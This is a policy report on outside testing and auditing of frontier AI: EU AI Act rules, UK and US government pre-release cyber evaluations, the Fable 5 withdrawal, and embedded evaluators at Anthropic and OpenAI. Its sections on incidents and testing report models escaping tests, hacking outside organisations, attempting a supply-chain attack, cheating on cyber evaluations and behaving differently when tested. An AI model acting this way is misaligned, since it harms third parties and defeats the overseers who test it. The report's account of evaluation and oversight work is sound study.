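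As a stopgap, the amending regulation allows bodies that already assess products under other laws, such as those on medical devices, to assess the AI in those products too, if their existing designation included checks on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, much of the outside assessment of AI may fall to organisations whose main experience is with other technology.

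When the EU's two medical device laws took effect in 2021 and 2022, very few notified bodies had been designated to assess products, according to a proposal to revise the laws (European Commission, 2025). Bottlenecks followed, and the EU extended the transition because important devices might have disappeared from the market. By the time of the proposal, governments had designated 51 bodies under one law and 19 under the other. The AI Act will send far fewer products to outside bodies, but for biometric systems a shortage of standards would increase demand for notified bodies, which governments have been slow to designate.

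### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

General-purpose models get no CE mark, and no notified body examines them. Developers must document certain facts about these models, including the models' energy use. They must also evaluate models with "systemic risk" and reduce the risks. These are roughly the models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale.

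The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet the EU AI Act's safety and security requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Developers can rely on the Code to show compliance, but it doesn't create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

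Signatories to the Code agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The Code lists four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A qualified evaluator must know the risk being tested, have experience testing models and have adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees.

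"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that the developer does not control the evaluator's conclusions. The definition leaves some doubt about evaluators that developers pay, because it sets no threshold for how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. The developer judges whether the evaluator qualifies. No public authority designates these evaluators, and the Code does not require accreditation.

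The Code is more demanding about evaluators' working conditions. They should get adequate computing power and engineering support, and at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's internal activity and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and test the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

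A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must present no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and have no other known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The reference can be a model released before the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. So a new model can avoid outside testing because it resembles an old one that no outsider tested. A developer's new flagship will usually outscore its predecessors, so this exemption probably matters most for smaller and cheaper models.

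The other exemption applies if the developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer may then release the model anyway, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The public may learn little about the results. Signatories publish a summary of their report on the model if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the findings and safeguards at a high level, but it need not include a grade, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information.

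### The dispute over compulsory testing

The drafters argued over outside testing from the start. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes an early version that called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued during the final round of drafting that such testing should be compulsory, mainly because of the conflict of interest. Testers of these models have a lot of freedom in choosing methods, so a developer that tests its own model can choose methods that give favorable results. Soder and Oueslati noted that EU law already requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits for very large online platforms. They also argued that small European companies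 building products on these models have little power to demand evidence from a large developer and cannot easily test the models themselves, while the cost of an assessment is minor for a developer that spends millions or billions on training.

The comparison with boilers is weaker because evaluators of frontier models lack the agreed test methods that boiler inspectors have. The platform audits are a closer parallel because the EU made them compulsory when that field was also young. The conflict of interest remains when a developer hires an outside evaluator, as the Gujarat audits showed.

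Industry groups opposed a strict requirement for external risk assessments. During the drafting, companies argued that the Act permits either internal or external testing, so a code meant to explain the Act should leave the choice to them. They preferred more flexible outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some industry groups still called the external assessments "burdensome" after the final Code appeared.

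Developers have to pay the evaluator and have their engineers support the tests, and four weeks of outside testing can delay a release while competitors go ahead. Leaks are a more serious concern, because an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and that version could do harm if it got out. The Code includes security measures for this risk. Still, testing only after release may be too late if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

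Expertise is also scarce, and experience with medical devices supports the industry's worry about bottlenecks. Soder and Oueslati accepted that the field was young and proposed an exemption for developers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. They expected a firm requirement to draw new evaluators into the market. The final Code contains a very similar exemption, but not the AI Office accreditation they also wanted. Without an official list of qualified evaluators, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer that failed to find one had searched properly.

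### The Commission's own evaluations

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it, so it does not have to rely on evaluators that the developer chooses. The Commission can then require changes, restrict the model or order its withdrawal, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

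The first cases under the Act may concern accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests under the new rules covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

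On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who was more cautious, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the companies' tests. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The lawyers' argument would be weaker for any model that was already on the market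 when the incident happened.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Code offers this view some support. Its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the market but cannot fine its developer for a break-in during pre-release testing.

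## Government testing of frontier models before release

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models earlier than the European Commission can, while the developer can still fix a model or hold it back. Both are government institutes, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both rely on developers agreeing to provide their models.

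### What the testers receive and examine

A chatbot that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, so developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can also test in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet.

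Other tests leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to get past. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a simple pass mark would fail them all. But for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months apart from it, a difference that a rating should report to buyers.

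Some outside testers get less than a week to test a model before release, while others get more than 20 working days, which is long enough to design new tasks for it.

Government institutes mostly test for risks that worry security agencies. AISI studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the strength of safeguards, and models that act against their instructions. It also does some work on how AI influences people. Hatheway (2026) criticises CAISI in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* for concentrating on national security and leaving out matters such as privacy. A school choosing a homework assistant would learn little from either institute about how accurately the assistant answers history questions.

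The institutes publish selectively. AISI posts results for named models, most often on cyberattacks, and describes its tasks without revealing the solutions. NIST's May announcement gave the number of CAISI's evaluations but didn't list the models.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the harder challenges, AISI averaged each model's results over five runs, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before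 April 2025.

These challenges test skills in isolation, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

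The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended company. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems along the way, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial ones.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack twice in ten attempts. If a rating gave the two models different grades on this evidence, the difference could be due to luck. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparison because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

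AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A grade based on the earlier checkpoint would therefore have been out of date, even though the model was still called "Mythos Preview".

In July the two institutes used The Last Ones again, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on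 20 of the flaws on average.

Kimi K3 was a weaker attacker than the American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to get their results. A single safety score would have to combine lower capability with weaker protection, and no formula is obviously right. It seems better to report capability and protection separately.

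By then, four publicly released closed models had also finished The Last Ones, and the best of them did so in seven of ten attempts. A scheme owner who in April had set the top grade at "completes the attack" would have needed a harder test by the summer.

Testing can also do harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised software supply-chain attack. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester can't rely on the final score without checking how the model got it.

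### The June executive order

CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

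President Trump signed a broader executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for releasing these models. Under it, developers could give the government early access and help it choose "trusted partners", who would get the models before the public.

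The final order asks for up to 30 days' access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Defense One describes this as access before public release, but the order says up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Public release could therefore come considerably more than a month after the government gets access.

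On licensing, the order says only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. It does not forbid agencies to impose licensing, although Defense One reports that it does. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

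On 9 June Anthropic released two models that shared the same underlying network. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June the government used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

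Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. US officials, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

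A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method over 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

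Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the flaw look minor. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government was worried about misuse by the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the old ones justified a withdrawal. Without the government's own findings, outsiders can't tell whether it had discovered a serious risk, overreacted to a small one or applied a stricter standard than its testers had.

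Anthropic argues that the industry lacks an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to find. A published scale like this would at least let others ask whether the government treated two similar cases alike.

### The argument over licensing

OpenAI came under the same pressure two weeks later. On 26 June, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

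The Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. A developer can't easily refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

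Supporters of the testing programme can reply that no law requires a developer to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* interprets the order as favouring voluntary cooperation over mandates. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and courts would probably block any attempt quickly. Supporters can also argue that export controls are a separate power, which the government would have had without any testing programme.

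The disagreement is about what would happen to a developer that refused to take part, and the Anthropic case doesn't settle it. The Center for American Progress suggests that the government was punishing companies for not complying, but Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for weeks before the launch. The case is better evidence that cooperation doesn't protect a developer. Still, if officials can withdraw a model within days, a company planning a launch has good reason to seek approval, whatever the order calls the process. For the leading American developers, the arrangement looks close to licensing in practice, but without some of the usual protections of a licence, such as published conditions.

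### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to hear the details at a White House briefing, and that companies left out would struggle to decide whether to join.

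The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

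Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. The tasks may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, or reveal what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. A developer that saw the tasks could also train its model on them.

These reasons justify hiding the test questions more than they justify hiding the criteria. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that some details should stay classified, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. He argues that models are tested partly so that the public can trust them, and that nobody can trust a test without knowing who ran it or what it measured. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, made a similar case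 in a letter to the president, adding that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

A better argument for hiding the criteria is that developers might aim just below a known threshold, much as the Gujarat auditors' readings bunched just under the legal limit. But the planned briefing was for the large developers. If it included the thresholds, the companies best able to exploit them would know them, and secrecy would keep them only from the public and smaller competitors.

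AISI's published tests show how to address much of the security argument against publication. Its account of The Last Ones gives the number of steps, attempts and tokens, the scores of other models and the limits of the simulation. An attacker could not learn from this how to break into a network. A government could publish at least this much detail and withhold its most sensitive tasks.

### What government tests could add to a rating

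Government testers can be useful to a rating scheme because, unlike many private testers, they don't depend on fees from the developer, may know about threats from classified sources, and can run the same tasks on models from competing companies. The scheme owner could publish the government testers' results for cyberattack capability and safeguards separately, with the checkpoint, date, token budget and number of attempts. A second institute could repeat some of the tests without releasing the questions, and the joint work on Kimi K3 suggests that the British and American institutes could do this.

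Government testers' independence has limits. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to the US government for testing, and some US agencies buy from the companies whose models the government tests. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label it a "supply chain risk". A buyer would want to see the evidence behind a poor CAISI grade for Anthropic, or a good one for a competitor, although none of this shows that CAISI's results are biased.

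While the criteria and results stay closed, a test under the American framework can contribute very little to a public rating. The scheme owner could report that a test took place, but buyers might mistake this for approval. Fable 5 had been through government testing, yet the government forced it off the market three days after its release. The scheme owner also could not explain why one model earned a higher grade than another, or give a developer the information it needed to contest a low grade.

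The government would need to publish all the results, including the bad ones, as well as the criteria. If officials chose which results to release, buyers would see only a selection, as in New York, where employers decided which audits the public saw. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a hospital could not use even the full results to judge whether a model gives the right dose.

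## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Government institutes mostly test models that developers hand over. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let some private evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see training records, internal monitoring and models that the public cannot use. These "embedded evaluators", as people in the field call them, are supposed to have access similar to an employee's, but the two companies differ a great deal in how much they allow.

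### Why testing from outside was too thin

For several years, private evaluators usually got access to a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI has worked this way since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test how well the model could deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and work for long periods without supervision.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. Developers use new models internally, often long before release. During that time, a model with aims of its own could start running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.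 Apollo cites the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which testing the finished model could not have caught because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and wanted to be embedded, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

Early in 2026, four companies gave METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated regardless of companies' release schedules. Each company decided which non-public facts about it METR could publish.

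METR also sent employees into AI companies for short periods. According to METR's *Updates*, one spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another, working with a colleague from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. An evaluator with access only to the finished models could not have run either test.

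Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason for embedding evaluators. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can examine this material privately and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

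Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun hosting outside evaluators, starting with six people from METR. They have company equipment and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

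A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask for redactions and a delay before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
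|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Staff subject to OpenAI's approval, six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks, including how far AI speeds up its research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
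| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal. The right matters because Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a term quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that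 OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

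Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

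Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms.

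### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative results so far come from Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Faster research leaves people less time to notice that a new model is dangerous.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026) on the website of his company, Seikouri, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more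 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So METR was able to disagree publicly with the company while six METR staff had access there.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the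 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because another expert might have read the same material differently.

OpenAI's embedded evaluators have had little time to find anything. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months run until at least March 2027.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

Before either arrangement began, more than 100 people signed an open letter on how embedding should work, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several others work for evaluators, among them the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, though all signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions and recommends the Forum's AEF-1 standard as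 one way to put such conditions into practice. METR (2025) reports that its staff helped to write that standard. Evaluators have thus had a large part in setting the terms on which companies should admit them, and wider access also gives them more work, but most of the conditions would restrict the evaluators too.

The first condition is independence. A company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. METR does well on this condition at both companies. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to models and computing credits. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is harder to assess because it has a role in improving OpenAI's training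 and OpenAI is reportedly interested in buying it. Accenture would not meet the condition if it did other significant business with Anthropic.

The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI has four, but their first assessments all concern alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) and related safeguards, so none covers, for example, whether a model could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range, since SecureBio specialises in biological risks, but only METR has employee-like access. METR has already used its freedom to report disagreements.

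Neither company fully meets the condition on transparency. The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic can redact any non-public information, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to do the same. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is a clearer breach, since the risks of such models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI does better on the requirement, also part of this condition, that evaluators be able to speak freely to the company's board. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take complaints directly to the committee.

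Evaluators should also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. METR could survive a dispute with either company because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and Transluce receives no fee that it could lose. But a company can also retaliate by offering less access next time. OpenAI has particular leverage over Transluce because the two have yet to agree on the details of the 2027 assessment.

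The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition, but OpenAI doesn't, by Transluce's own account. This difference also affects how much confidence people can have in an audit, which the proposed AI Assurance Levels are meant to grade.

### The White House accord

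Six companies have promised to use outside evaluators or auditors of some kind. On 29 September, President Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia.

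The two-page accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
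3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start".

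It also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor could be judging controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system and sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would probably gain business from such rules. But her description of the gap is accurate, and certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 already follow similar rules.

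The accord set no dates. In December, the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an auditor from outside the company |
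| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

These promises remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that an auditor would normally check them against. In the meantime, an auditor could help identify what is missing, but this would not be an audit under the ISO/IEC definition. An auditor that helped write the standards would also have the conflict that Desai describes.

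OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to keep its promises under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", would cover METR or Transluce. The December list uses the words "hire" and "auditor", so it is unclear whether an unpaid evaluator on a six-week visit would qualify.

### Access, closeness and choice

Critics doubt that embedding will produce reliable findings, even where the access is good. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, traces the problem to the science, which has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also do not usually make standardised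 safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. Cotra thinks evaluators have a valuable role, but that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" overstates what anyone can do. She wants the evidence itself made public, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgements.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, makes a related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026): evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. (Her company may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators.)

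Supporters of embedding accept much of this. The Evaluator Forum's letter calls embedding a complement to public transparency and to access for other researchers. Apollo would reply that some evidence exists only inside the company. METR's work at Anthropic gives both sides some support. METR needed the private report to calculate the figure of 1.97, but most of its best evidence is now hidden from anyone who wants to repeat the analysis. A rating scheme could use METR's conclusions as expert opinion, but not as a laboratory measurement that a second laboratory can check.

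Evaluators may also grow too close to the people they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR too small for the job, and rejects Amodei's comparison with banking because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't send its government supervisor away.

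METR's supporters can cite its conflict-of-interest policy and, more persuasively, its record. In May 2026, METR publicly said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

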